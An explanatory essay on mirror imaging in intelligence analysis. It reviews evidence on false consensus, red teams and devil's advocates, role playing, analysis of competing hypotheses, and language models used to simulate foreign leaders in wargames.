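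The false consensus effect has held up well. Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, in *False Consensus Effect*, cite a 1985 meta-analysis of 115 tests that found a moderate effect. They also describe a 2024 study in which lobbyists, journalists and other unelected members of the political elite overestimated how closely public opinion matched their own views. These people resemble intelligence analysts more than undergraduates do, but they were judging their own public, not a foreign government.

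### One's own choice as evidence

Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that the gap doesn't prove anyone made a mistake. In *A message from psychologists to economists* (1999), he compared the students to two people drawing from a bag of red and blue chips in unknown proportions. If one draws a blue chip and the other a red one, they should give different estimates of how many chips are blue, because they have seen different evidence. A student's own choice is likewise a sample of one Stanford student, and ignoring it would mean discarding evidence.

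If every proportion of blue chips is equally likely at the start, the best estimate of the blue share after *n* draws, *k* of them blue, is (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2). One blue chip gives 2/3 and one red chip gives 1/3, so a reasonable gap is 33 percentage points. The gap between the two groups of Stanford students was 29 points, so by this standard they didn't project too much. But they presumably knew something about their fellow students beforehand, so they should have adjusted their estimates less than someone drawing from an unknown bag.

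Later experiments suggest that people do project too much once they have other evidence. In *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, Krueger and Clement (1994) told students how a stranger had answered a question about himself or herself. Students gave their own answer more than twice the weight of the stranger's, though each was only one person's answer. In another test, students learned that 20 randomly chosen people had all agreed to wear the sandwich board. The estimates of students who would have agreed themselves still differed by about 15 points from the estimates of those who wouldn't, when one extra person's choice should have made a difference of less than 5. Explaining the bias to people beforehand didn't reduce it. But their estimates were only slightly accurate, and would have lost that accuracy without projection.

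Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, found that the value of projecting one's own attitudes onto others depends on who they are. His subjects guessed the attitudes of their fellow graduate students, their spouses or the average married American consumer. Overall, 65 per cent would have been more accurate if they had relied more on their own attitudes. Only 16 per cent projected too much onto fellow students and 24 per cent onto spouses, but 63 per cent projected too much onto consumers. According to Dawes, the attitudes of the business students among Hoch's subjects were negatively related to those of consumers, so their own opinions were a misleading guide.

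A foreign rival seems more like the consumers in Hoch's research than the spouses. But people seem to project less onto groups they don't belong to. Robbins and Krueger (2005), in *Social Projection to Ingroups and Outgroups*, reviewed the research and found that projection onto other groups was positive but small. Riketta and Sacramento (2008), in *'They Cooperate With Us, So They Are Like Me'*, report that the average correlation in that review between how people described themselves and how they described a group was 0.46 for their own group and 0.13 for other groups. In Riketta and Sacramento's two experiments, people judged another group to be less like themselves when it was competing with their group than when it was cooperating.

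These results are a reason not to treat the sandwich-board study as proof that analysts mirror image their enemies. Still, most of the research on groups concerns traits and attitudes, not forecasts of what a rival will do.

### When projecting helps

Suppose an analyst has to predict whether a foreign leader will back down in each of a series of disputes. He can assume the leader will do what he would do himself, or he can use weak evidence about the leader that is right 60 per cent of the time. Leaders who come from a political system like the analyst's and face similar pressures make the same choice he would 80 per cent of the time. Leaders who face very different pressures do so only 30 per cent of the time.

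| Method | Correct out of 100, similar leader | Correct out of 100, different leader |
|---|---|---|
| Go by his own choice | 80 | 30 |
| Go by the weak evidence | 60 | 60 |

An analyst who refuses to mirror image loses 20 correct forecasts with the similar leader and gains 30 with the different one. Usually he won't know for certain which kind he is dealing with. If he thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the leader is similar, predicting that the leader will do what he himself would do will be right with a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65. That is slightly better than relying on the weak evidence, and it remains better as long as the chance of similarity is above 60 per cent.

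An analyst who would back down in a rival leader's place can reasonably predict that the leader will too, but he should tell his government that there is a 35 per cent chance the leader will not. He would be wrong to state the forecast with 80 per cent confidence, as if he knew that the leader was like him.

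## Red teams and devil's advocates: the record

Analysts find it hard to see which of their ideas about a rival come from their own side, so governments have tried appointing other people to point them out. A red team plays the adversary and has to form its own picture of the rival. A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing judgement, whatever he believes, and only has to show that the evidence for it is weak.

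Red teams and devil's advocates have sometimes noticed things that the regular analysts missed, but leaders have seldom acted on their findings. There seems to be no well-documented case in which either prevented a surprise, though some successes may have gone unrecorded.

### Kent's mock Kremlin

In his essay on Cuba, Kent wrote that intelligence services had been setting up red teams since at least the First World War. Some had even dressed the members in enemy uniforms and had them speak the enemy's sort of broken English. He described one unnamed service that built a mock Kremlin staff from its own officers and some former Communists. They soon became "spirited dialecticians" and found faultless Marxist answers to Soviet problems, but Kent thought no actual Soviet leader would have taken those answers seriously.

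The mock staff avoided mirror imaging, but its members answered as textbook Communists would, rather than as the particular men running the Soviet Union, who had their own fears and sources of information. A former party member could explain the doctrine, but he had no special knowledge of what Khrushchev expected Kennedy to do.

This is one anecdote from a man defending his own office, and he doesn't mention any forecast the mock staff got wrong. His alternative was to rely on the CIA's Soviet experts, who were wrong about Cuba. Smith notes that red teams had become a common technique by 2007, but he gives no case in which one did better than the experts. In a fair test, both groups would write down their forecasts before the event. No intelligence service seems to have published such a test.

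### Israel's devil's advocate

The longest-running experiment is the devil's advocate office that Israeli military intelligence set up after the 1973 war. Kuperwasser's *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007) describes how it worked when he held senior posts there. The office wrote papers arguing against the analysis departments' work, and others on sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment thought unlikely. Its staff were experienced officers whom the analysts respected. Their memos went directly to the director of military intelligence and all the major decision-makers, so the departments they criticized couldn't block them.

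Any analyst could also write a "different opinion" memo disputing his own department's conclusions, but few did. Kuperwasser suggests that the official papers may already have included analysts' views, and says senior officers didn't criticize people who wrote such memos. That tolerance had limits by 2023. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, cite a report that a senior commander threatened a sentry on the Gaza border with court-martial if she kept talking "nonsense" about what she was seeing.

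A 2023 Hebrew history of the office by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza, who had access to internal documents, explains why the job is hard to do for long. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision* reviews their findings. The office is far too small to read all the research it checks, and it sometimes criticizes analysts without knowing what they have already considered. If it criticizes them too harshly, it may lose its place in the discussions where they form their views. Its influence has also depended on how much each intelligence chief trusted its head. One chief, Tamir Hayman, made it a civilian body, and by 2023, according to Hanauer and Connell, it consisted of one civilian and a few reservists.

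The history argues against judging the office by whether its assessments come true, because its purpose is to make analysts compete over how to interpret the evidence. That is partly right, since someone who always argues against good analysts will usually be wrong. But without that test, it is almost impossible to show that the office has failed, and the competition might only give analysts practice in defending a mistake.

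### The warnings of September 2023

In the three weeks before Hamas attacked, the head of the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit warned four times that Hamas might soon start a confrontation, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He sent notes to senior decision-makers in the army and the government on 21 and 26 September. He made the same case at a yearly assessment meeting on the 26th and in front of the head of military intelligence on the 27th, ten days before the attack.

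He reasoned that Hamas saw the strategic situation changing, because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, was showing signs of recovery. He considered what Hamas stood to lose by doing nothing, a question that analysts in the earlier cases tended to overlook. He needed no secret source for this, since newspapers were reporting the Saudi talks.

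The account is based on a letter he wrote in December 2023, after the attack, which an Israeli television channel quoted. He also seems to have expected something much smaller than thousands of men overrunning a division. Hanauer and Connell cite another Israeli report whose headline quotes him as having imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts", so even a general who believed him completely might have prepared for the wrong thing.

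If the letter is accurate, the office had a better picture of Hamas than the departments it was checking, and its warnings reached the intended people. Nobody appears to have acted on them. Hanauer and Connell think the office was badly understaffed but doubt that more staff would have helped, because the leaders were unwilling to be persuaded. The army's red teams, whose job was to think like Hamas, had mostly shared the leaders' view.

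Readers have a reason besides stubbornness to give little weight to warnings from an office that has to disagree. Suppose leaders think there is a 5 per cent chance of an attack. The office would write a warning 90 per cent of the time if an attack were coming and 60 per cent of the time if not, because its job is to disagree. Its warning should then raise the leaders' estimate only to about 7 per cent. If an ordinary department would warn 60 per cent of the time before an attack but only 5 per cent of the time otherwise, its warning should raise the estimate to about 39 per cent. Readers learn little from the fact that a devil's advocate disagrees, so they have to judge his argument, which takes more time and more willingness to be wrong.

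### Sincere and assigned dissent

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether a devil's advocate is as useful as a sincere dissenter. In experiments she and her colleagues published in 2001, small groups discussed a problem while one person argued against the majority. That person either appeared sincere or was known to be playing devil's advocate at the experimenters' request. The sincere dissenter led people to think of more and better solutions than any of three kinds of devil's advocate did, including one who the group knew held the view he was arguing for. In a related experiment, people who heard a devil's advocate came up with more thoughts supporting their initial view.

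The head of the Israeli office was in much the same position as the advocate who believed his own case. By his account, he really expected Hamas to act, but his colleagues knew that his job required him to argue against them whatever he believed.

Nemeth's groups solved problems in a laboratory, and she measured how they thought, so her results don't show that sincere dissenters forecast a rival's behaviour more accurately. Assigned dissent also seems better than none. In 1990 the management scholar Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments and found that groups using a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that followed an expert's recommendation.

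An agency can look for people who already disagree sincerely, though it can't order anyone to. In 2023 Israel had a sergeant who believed that Hamas meant to carry out its plan to attack Israel. It also had a devil's advocate office whose memos went directly to top officials, but the sergeant's emails went to senior intelligence officers, who could put off discussing them.

### Why Washington turned the idea down

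Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973*, describes how William Colby, who became CIA director a month before the war, asked his staff for an automatic way to challenge a consensus. In January 1974 his deputy, General Daniel Graham, had a staff member play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. Graham then suggested that when agencies disagreed over an estimate, the dissenting agencies should take that role. He also proposed adding a clearly labelled artificial dissent to estimates that passed unanimously year after year.

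Colby's staff spent most of 1974 studying the idea and interviewed current and former managers of analysis. Most opposed creating a formal office. They thought analysts should argue out their differences early, among themselves. They said a person playing a role drifts towards extreme positions, partly because everyone knows he is playing it. One asked what a policymaker was supposed to do with a second opinion that the agencies had no reason to think correct. A few conceded that the exercise might be worthwhile when the unlikely outcome would be very serious for the United States. The staff noticed that the versions managers found most acceptable were the least likely to have any real effect. The agencies never adopted a formal system.

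The managers' worry about confusing policymakers shaped what the CIA did later. In the essay that Bruce reprinted, Davis says that the main audience for devil's advocacy is other analysts. They usually keep their original judgement, but he thinks the exercise is worthwhile even if it only makes them recheck their reasoning. Aiming it at analysts spares the president arguments that nobody believes. It also means that an outsider can't tell analysts who reconsidered and were right from those who never seriously reconsidered.

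One early American exercise got a leader's attention because he had asked for it. During the Vietnam War, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara wanted to know whether the Vietnamese Communists would keep fighting. CIA analysts answered in 1966 with a paper that took the Communists' point of view. The analysts judged that the operations Washington was planning probably wouldn't break the Communists' will. They were right, and McNamara was already having doubts of his own, but the war went on for years.

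### The Red Cell and the law of 2004

Within days of the September 2001 attacks, CIA director George Tenet set up a small group called the Red Cell to imagine what al-Qaeda might do next and tell senior officials things that made them uncomfortable. He chose its members more for imagination than for knowledge of terrorism. They could use classified reports, and their short papers went to senior readers without the usual rounds of seeking agreement from other offices. In Davis's experience, colleagues tend to water down unusual arguments during that process.

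The Red Cell has done much more than play the enemy. In a February 2010 paper, which WikiLeaks published, it considered what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an "exporter of terrorism". Other governments might then ask Washington to hand over American suspects, or stop helping it to catch foreign ones. The paper addressed the mistake of assuming that others see us as we see ourselves.

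Former officials praised the CIA's Red Cell to Micah Zenko, an American researcher who interviewed more than 200 people for his book *Red Team* (2015). Their praise is reasonable evidence that people in power read its papers. Nobody outside the CIA can say how often the Red Cell was right, and even the CIA would have trouble judging its accuracy, because it usually explored possibilities instead of making forecasts.

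Agencies that have such a group available may not use it. In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the agencies had been so sure Iraq had active weapons programmes that they hadn't used red teams, devil's advocates or similar methods to test the idea. Congress responded that December in its intelligence reform law, which required the new director of national intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies carried out "alternative analysis" (its term for red-team analysis) "as appropriate". The phrase "as appropriate" let the agencies decide when to do it, and they are least likely to think it appropriate when they feel certain.

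Hanauer and Connell write that American standards now require every analyst to consider plausible alternatives, and that all are trained to do so. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* recommends this approach over relying on lone designated contrarians. But a task assigned to everyone can end up neglected. In 2011 the director of national intelligence abolished the post of national intelligence officer for warning, on the grounds that all analysts were responsible for warning. According to Hanauer and Connell, analysts get little or no training in warning.

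One well-known alternative analysis could later be checked against the facts. In 2011 the CIA thought it had found Osama bin Laden in a house in Pakistan, and the head of the National Counterterrorism Center asked a few analysts who hadn't worked on the case to test that conclusion. One of them put the chance that he was there at only 40 per cent, while the CIA's lead analyst put it at 90 per cent or more. President Obama ordered the raid anyway, and bin Laden was there. The new team may have read the evidence more soberly, since nobody had seen his face, but they moved the estimate away from the truth and didn't change the decision. They were also testing whether he was in the house, which somebody already knew, and that is easier than judging a rival's intentions.

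### The fleet that came back

In the summer of 2002 the American military ran a war game called Millennium Challenge, which cost about $250 million and involved some 13,500 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the forces of an imaginary country in the Persian Gulf. The American side expected to intercept his communications, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier. It also expected to choose when the fighting began, but Van Riper attacked the approaching fleet first, with missiles and swarms of small boats. He sank 16 ships in the simulation, including an aircraft carrier.

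The organizers refloated the ships and carried on. They then restricted what Van Riper's side could do, for instance by making it expose its air defences so that American forces could destroy them. He stepped down as commander in protest.

General Peter Pace, then the second most senior American officer, defended restoring the fleet. Thousands of real troops had exercises scheduled for the following days, and ending the game would have wasted those exercises. This is a good reason for restoring the fleet, but it doesn't justify restricting the enemy afterwards. The command that ran the game later admitted in its report that the enemy's freedom was "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted".

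Van Riper had shown that American planners assumed an enemy would depend on electronic communications, as they did, and would wait to be attacked. The game is good evidence that the American plan was fragile, but it is poor evidence of what Iran or Iraq would do, because Van Riper was an American general who knew American weaknesses and wasn't trying to reproduce the thinking of any particular government. Iraq did not strike first when the United States invaded in 2003. Some of Van Riper's success may also have come from flaws in the simulation, including the way it handled the ships' defences.

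The organizers didn't listen to Van Riper while the game was running. Some naval officers did recall his simulated attack in January 2008, when Iranian speedboats approached American warships in the Strait of Hormuz. But the Navy already had reason to worry about small boats before the game, because suicide bombers in one had killed 17 sailors on the destroyer *Cole* in 2000.

### The Army's school

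In 2004 the U.S. Army founded the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, a school for red teamers at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. It taught officers to examine their own assumptions, resist pressure to agree, and understand how people from other cultures might see a situation. Courses lasted from a few weeks to several months. Graduates joined commanders' staffs, where they could criticize plans while others were still writing them.

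A red teamer on a headquarters staff was close to the decision, but he worked for the person he was criticizing. A commander who disliked the criticism could ignore it or reassign him. The red teamer also spent much of his time on his own side's plan, so the plan could improve without anyone understanding the enemy better.

The Army closed the school in the early 2020s. No public study seems to have compared the plans of staffs with and without its graduates, so after more than fifteen years its supporters had mostly testimonials to defend it with. For the same reason, the closure doesn't show that the training was useless.

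### Israel since the attack

Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning*, finds that most of the structural changes recommended in Israel after the 1973 war, such as an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, never became permanent. Military intelligence resisted losing its leading role, and politicians weren't interested enough to insist on the changes. In June 2025, he saw only "very timid initial steps" towards fixing the structural causes of the 2023 intelligence failure.

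Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Military Intelligence moves to the battlefield* that the army has since doubled the number of intelligence officers in each battalion and given combat brigades their own collection specialists. Troops should learn sooner where the enemy is, but this would have helped little with the main mistake of 2023, when the army already had Hamas's plan and a written warning from its own devil's advocate.

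Some Israeli military thinkers have concluded that nobody can assess an adversary reliably. Roll cites Hanan Shai, a reserve colonel, who wants Israel to rely more on being able to defeat an enemy even when warning fails. Roll doesn't think strategic intelligence is obsolete, but he accepts that Israel will have to assume worse intentions than it used to, and says it is already doing so in Syria. If hostile intent becomes the prevailing assumption, the devil's advocate will have to argue that a neighbour doesn't want war.

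## Methods for seeing the rival's view, tested

An analyst can consider a dispute from the rival's side without a red team. He can imagine himself in the rival's place, act out the dispute with colleagues, score competing explanations in a table, or question a computer model of the foreign leader.

In controlled tests, imagining another person's view has not made people more accurate. Acting out a conflict roughly doubled accuracy, but the tests covered only a handful of past disputes. The best-known table method had almost no effect on working analysts' accuracy. Language models can play a plausible foreign official, but there is little evidence that they can predict what a real official will do.

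### Imagining and asking

Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, described tests of social judgement to 336 people, and 68 per cent predicted that participants would do better if told to imagine themselves in the other person's position. The psychologists then ran 25 experiments to test whether this was true.

In the first 15 experiments, participants read emotions from photographs of strangers, told real smiles from fake ones, or spotted lies. Some were told to adopt the other person's perspective "as if you were that person", and a control group received no special instruction. Across the 1,103 people in these two groups, the perspective takers were slightly less accurate, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Results varied between experiments, so it is safer to conclude that the instruction didn't help than that it reduced accuracy.

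In the next nine experiments, 825 people mostly predicted the tastes and opinions of their romantic partners or of strangers they had just met. Perspective taking again did not improve accuracy overall.

The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking about the partner's opinions. One member of each of 104 couples predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about half or all of the statements.

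| What the predictor did first | Ratings predicted exactly, out of 20 | Ratings the predictor thought were right |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements | 6.4 to 7.4 | 13.5 to 14.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Random guessing would get about three answers right. People who imagined their partner's day did little better, but thought they had got more than 13 right. Unlike a short conversation, imagining gave them no new information.

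Findings about couples may not apply to hostile governments. Hoch found that people's own views are a better guide to a spouse's views than to the average consumer's, so an analyst facing a very different rival might gain more from taking its perspective than these couples did. But Eyal and colleagues cite experiments on competitive negotiation in which people who took their opponent's perspective overestimated how selfish he would be. An analyst who tries to think like an enemy could likewise overestimate its selfishness, which is the opposite error to mirror imaging.

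The other difference is that a partner answers honestly. A government can't expect a rival to say truthfully whether it plans to attack, so it relies on spies, intercepted messages and people who have worked for the rival's leaders. Information from those sources can go out of date, as Israel's did before the 1973 war.

### Acting the conflict out

The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tested the same advice on real conflicts. They gave people a description of a dispute, usually disguised, and a list of possible decisions, then scored each forecast against what the parties had decided. The disputes included a nurses' pay claim, a company takeover and a quarrel between countries over river water.

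In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) collected 101 forecasts from 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 107 from 103 second-year university students. The forecasters had to think about how each party would see the situation before predicting what it would decide. Across nine conflicts, the experts were right 31 per cent of the time and the second-year students 33 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for guessing. But when groups of novices took the parties' roles and negotiated with one another, their decisions matched the real ones 60 per cent of the time.

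Armstrong gave Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's magazine, similar figures for five conflicts. People using unaided judgement were right 27 per cent of the time and 21 game theorists 28 per cent, so knowing the theory of conflict seems to have added almost nothing. The 352 students who role-played the conflicts were right 61 per cent of the time.

The role players had no secret information about the parties, so their advantage probably came from interacting with each other. Suppose a dispute is decided by four moves, each a response to the one before, and a lone forecaster has a 75 per cent chance of predicting each move correctly if he got the earlier ones right. His chance of predicting all four is 0.75⁴, or about 32 per cent. Role players don't have to predict the other side's replies, because another player makes them. They also feel some of the pressure that an offer or an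 insult creates, which a person reading alone may underestimate.

If this explanation is right, role playing should help most when the outcome depends on how the parties respond to each other, and less when it depends on a private belief that nobody in the room knows about. Students could have played Kennedy and Khrushchev convincingly in 1962, but unless the Soviet players' brief included Khrushchev's expectation that the Americans would give way, they would have had to guess it.

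The 60 per cent figure may be unreliable. Hundreds of people took part, but they forecast only nine conflicts, and recruiting more students wouldn't make up for that. If the method's accuracy varied by 30 percentage points from one conflict to another, the average over nine would have a standard error of 30/√9, or 10 points, so the true figure could easily be 45 or 75. The researchers also chose the conflicts and wrote the roles knowing how each had ended, so they might have let hints slip into the briefs. They were the method's leading advocates too, so tests by people with no stake in it would be stronger evidence.

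Most of the disputes were also between people from the same country. In *Role Playing*, Armstrong (2001) advised choosing players somewhat similar to the people they represent, which is hard to do when players in Washington represent members of the Politburo. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a report from the National Security Institute at George Mason University on a simulated Taiwan conflict, warns that mirror imaging may have influenced an aggressive choice by the Americans who played China.

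### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have put more effort into structured analytic techniques, set procedures meant to expose errors in analysis. The best known is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Heuer devised. In outline, the analyst should:

1. List all the plausible hypotheses, including unlikely ones.
2. List the evidence and assumptions that bear on them.
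3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Remove items that fit every hypothesis equally well, because they can't help to choose between them.
5. Prefer the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most in its favour.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a crucial item were wrong.
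7. Report how likely each hypothesis is, and which future events would change the ranking.

The method is supposed to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. It is less clear that it can counter mirror imaging. Suppose an analyst had used it on Cuba in September 1962:

| Evidence or assumption | Only defensive weapons | Nuclear missiles too |
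|---|---|---|
| Anti-aircraft missiles are arriving | Consistent | Consistent |
| Moscow isn't known to base such missiles abroad | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Washington would react fiercely | Consistent | Inconsistent |

The analyst discards the first item because it fits both hypotheses. The other two count against nuclear missiles, so the analyst reaches the same wrong answer as Kent's board. The mirror imaging is in the last cell, because a fierce American reaction is evidence against missiles only if Khrushchev expected one. ACH would have helped an analyst who wrote down the assumption "Khrushchev knows how we would react" at step 2 and questioned it at step 6, but an analyst who never noticed the assumption would have felt more confident in the wrong answer.

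### Trials with working analysts

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested this method, known as ACH, on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organization. Half, chosen at random, had a half-day of training in ACH and were told to use it. The other half could work however they liked.

The analysts had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and had 12 pieces of evidence, such as the language he spoke, with the probability of finding each piece in a member of each tribe. By Bayes' rule, he was most likely a Conda (46 per cent). Nine of the 25 analysts using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) chose the Conda (36 per cent), as did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer (33 per cent).

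The training did change how the analysts worked. Those using ACH were more likely to consider all the evidence and to notice which items were useful. Fifteen of them checked how far their conclusion depended on their assumptions, compared with one in the other group. But only five in the ACH group followed the method's central rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis, and nine reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own table.

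ACH also gives no guidance on base rates, which here means each tribe's share of the population. Only three of the ACH group used them, against 13 of the others. This probably mattered, because the evidence alone pointed about as strongly to the Conda as to the much rarer Acanda. Dividing each tribe's final probability by its share of the population measures that strength, and gives 46/30, or about 1.5, for the Conda and 8/5, or 1.6, for the Acanda. An analyst who ignored the base rates therefore had little basis for choosing between them. In a real warning problem, the base rate is how often governments in the rival's position have attacked, and an analyst absorbed in a table of recent reports can easily forget it.

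The tribe puzzle may be too tidy to resemble intelligence work. Dhami and colleagues see no reason why ACH should do better on murkier problems when it didn't help on a simple one. That is plausible, but a method for organizing messy evidence might help only when the evidence is messy. The training also lasted only half a day.

Results from other trials are only modestly encouraging. In an earlier trial with 24 people, ACH reduced confirmation bias only among those without analytic experience. Martha Whitesmith, a British scholar of intelligence, reported in 2019 that it didn't reduce the bias in her experiment. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) also criticize the table itself. They argue that working through the evidence item by item discourages analysts from noticing when two items depend on each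 other. For example, two reports of troop movements may come from the same informant.

None of these trials tested mirror imaging, because the captured man's tribe was a fact about the present and nobody had to work out what a foreign leader wanted or feared.

### What the agencies knew about their own methods

American intelligence agencies used structured techniques much more after their mistakes over Iraqi weapons, but they rarely checked whether the techniques worked. In their 2016 RAND report, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce name mirror imaging as one of the main biases the techniques should reduce. From interviews in 2014, they concluded that none of the agencies they asked about routinely measured how often analysts used the techniques or what effect they had.

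The researchers then read 63 intelligence papers as a pilot study. They found signs of a structured technique in six of 29 CIA assessments, four of 14 papers from the National Intelligence Council (which writes the joint estimates), and eight of 20 papers in a mixed sample from two agencies. Papers written with a technique generally covered more possible outcomes. In the others, analysts tended to assume that present trends would continue.

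Considering more outcomes is useful if it gets a government to prepare for an unwelcome one. But the reviewers didn't check which papers had proved right, and better analysts may have been more likely to choose the techniques. One paper set out several scenarios from a foreign government's point of view. Artner and colleagues couldn't tell whether its authors had reports that the government was thinking this way or had imagined themselves in its place. A president reading the paper would have had the same trouble, and the experiments on perspective taking suggest that the difference matters a great deal.

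The agencies did not pay for a larger follow-up.

### Language models as foreign leaders

The newest stand-ins for a rival are large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. According to The New York Times' *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), the CIA has spent two years developing a tool that lets analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The agency's chief technology officer praised how quickly and cheaply it had gone into use. The newspaper gave no figures on how often the virtual leaders' answers matched the real leaders' actions.

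*It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out how hard it is to get Chinese or Russian citizens with government connections to play in an American wargame. A language model is an attractive substitute because it is always available and was trained on far more Chinese and Russian text than most American players have read.

Researchers were building models of adversaries by hand long before chatbots. RAND's *Simple Culture-Informed Models of the Adversary* describes three decades of such models, which represented Soviet leaders, Saddam Hussein, Kim Jong Il and others and were designed partly to avoid mirror imaging. An analyst who disagreed with a simple hand-built model could find the assumption he disliked and change it, but he can't see which assumptions a language model's fluent answer rests on.

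*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) is the closest thing to a proper accuracy test, though it covers friendly politicians rather than rivals. It gave models descriptions of individual members and compared the simulated votes with the real ones. The models leaned towards the centre left, and extra information about a politician helped to steer them. Members vote often and in public, usually with their national party, so their votes should be much easier to predict than Putin's decision whether to invade.

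To test models in crises, researchers have mostly compared them with human players. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) summarizes a 2024 experiment in which models and national security experts faced the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and failed to capture meaningful differences between opponents. This is a serious failure in a model standing in for a rival, because analysts want to use it to learn how one leader differs from another.

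Newer studies differ on which way the models err. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. But *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared six models with human players in four crises and found the models cautious and inclined to stabilize the situation. The models rarely justified their choices by referring to an adversary or the balance of power, and their choices matched the human players' less closely in later rounds.

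The design of the game may explain some of this disagreement. An article in War on the Rocks describes a simulation in which the models kept finding ways out of a crisis until the designers gave one side an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, after which nuclear weapons were launched. The models were working out the consequences of a goal that people had chosen. If the designers misjudge what Beijing wants, a model playing Beijing will pursue the wrong aim, however well it reasons.

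### National differences or training text?

A model asked to play a Chinese official might draw on what Chinese officials have written, or on what Americans have written about them. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025), a review of the field, says training text is mostly English and Western, and models favour Western values as a result. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that the text is also skewed towards coercion, which would help explain the escalation in some nuclear games. A simulated adversary built from such text could reproduce the analysts' own assumptions and present them as a foreign leader's views.

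Asking a language model questions in the rival's language changes its answers. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) found that all 11 models took a more pro-China position in Mandarin than in English, wherever their developers were based. The Mandarin answers may reflect censorship's influence on what people can publish in Chinese, so they don't necessarily show how Chinese officials think.

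The effect is also unreliable in crises. *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026) tested whether models became more coercive when they played in another language. In Turkish, Llama 4 became much more coercive, Gemini 3.1 Pro became less coercive by about as much, and GPT-4o showed no clear change. If Turkish text carried a consistent Turkish approach to a crisis, the models should have moved in the same direction.

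Using a Chinese company's model isn't a simple solution either. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) traces national bias mainly to post-training, when developers shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned from text. The researchers used invented countries to rule out remembered facts about real ones. Qwen, a Chinese model, rated the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong highest and the English-sounding Bretherland lowest, while the French model Mistral rated Bretherland highest. But of the models from four Chinese companies, only Qwen showed a statistically significant shift towards China after post-training, and one shifted against it. A model's national bias therefore seems to depend a good deal on its developer's choices, which may have little to do with how the Politburo weighs a war.

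*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that language models often recommended less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. This bias could be dangerous when analysts are trying to warn of threats, because an analyst who took the recommendations for a forecast might expect Moscow to be more restrained than Washington.

Wolfe (2026), in *Playing the Adversary*, had an off-the-shelf AI system play Russia against NATO defence attachés in an imaginary Arctic crisis. The system put coherent pressure on them through economic coercion and deniable operations. It was weaker at portraying the psychology of Russia's leaders, the country's strategic culture and the volatile decisions of individuals. The system is therefore a useful practice opponent for officials, much as Van Riper was in Millennium Challenge, but the exercise gives little reason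 to rely on its forecasts.

Developers have already replaced several of the models in these experiments, and newer ones may play their roles better. But better reasoning wouldn't reveal what a leader has kept secret. Researchers also can't test a model fairly on the Cuban missile crisis or the Yom Kippur War, because its training data includes the outcomes.

### The evidence on adversaries in particular

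Role playing has the best evidence of these methods for predicting an adversary, because its tests compared forecasts with what real opponents decided. Very few of those opponents were hostile foreign governments, so the evidence for predicting them is still thin. Getting information from the other side has stronger experimental support, but the experiments used people who wanted their partners to understand them. ACH and the other table methods may make an analyst's reasoning easier to check, but nobody has shown that they improve forecasts of a rival's intentions.

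Better evidence would require many forecasts. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 170 disputes for each method to distinguish one that is right 60 per cent of the time from one that is right 45 per cent. Fewer would be enough if both methods forecast the same disputes. Surprise attacks are far too rare for this, but agencies also judge whether governments will sign agreements, impose sanctions, move troops or back down, and they could record and score those judgements.

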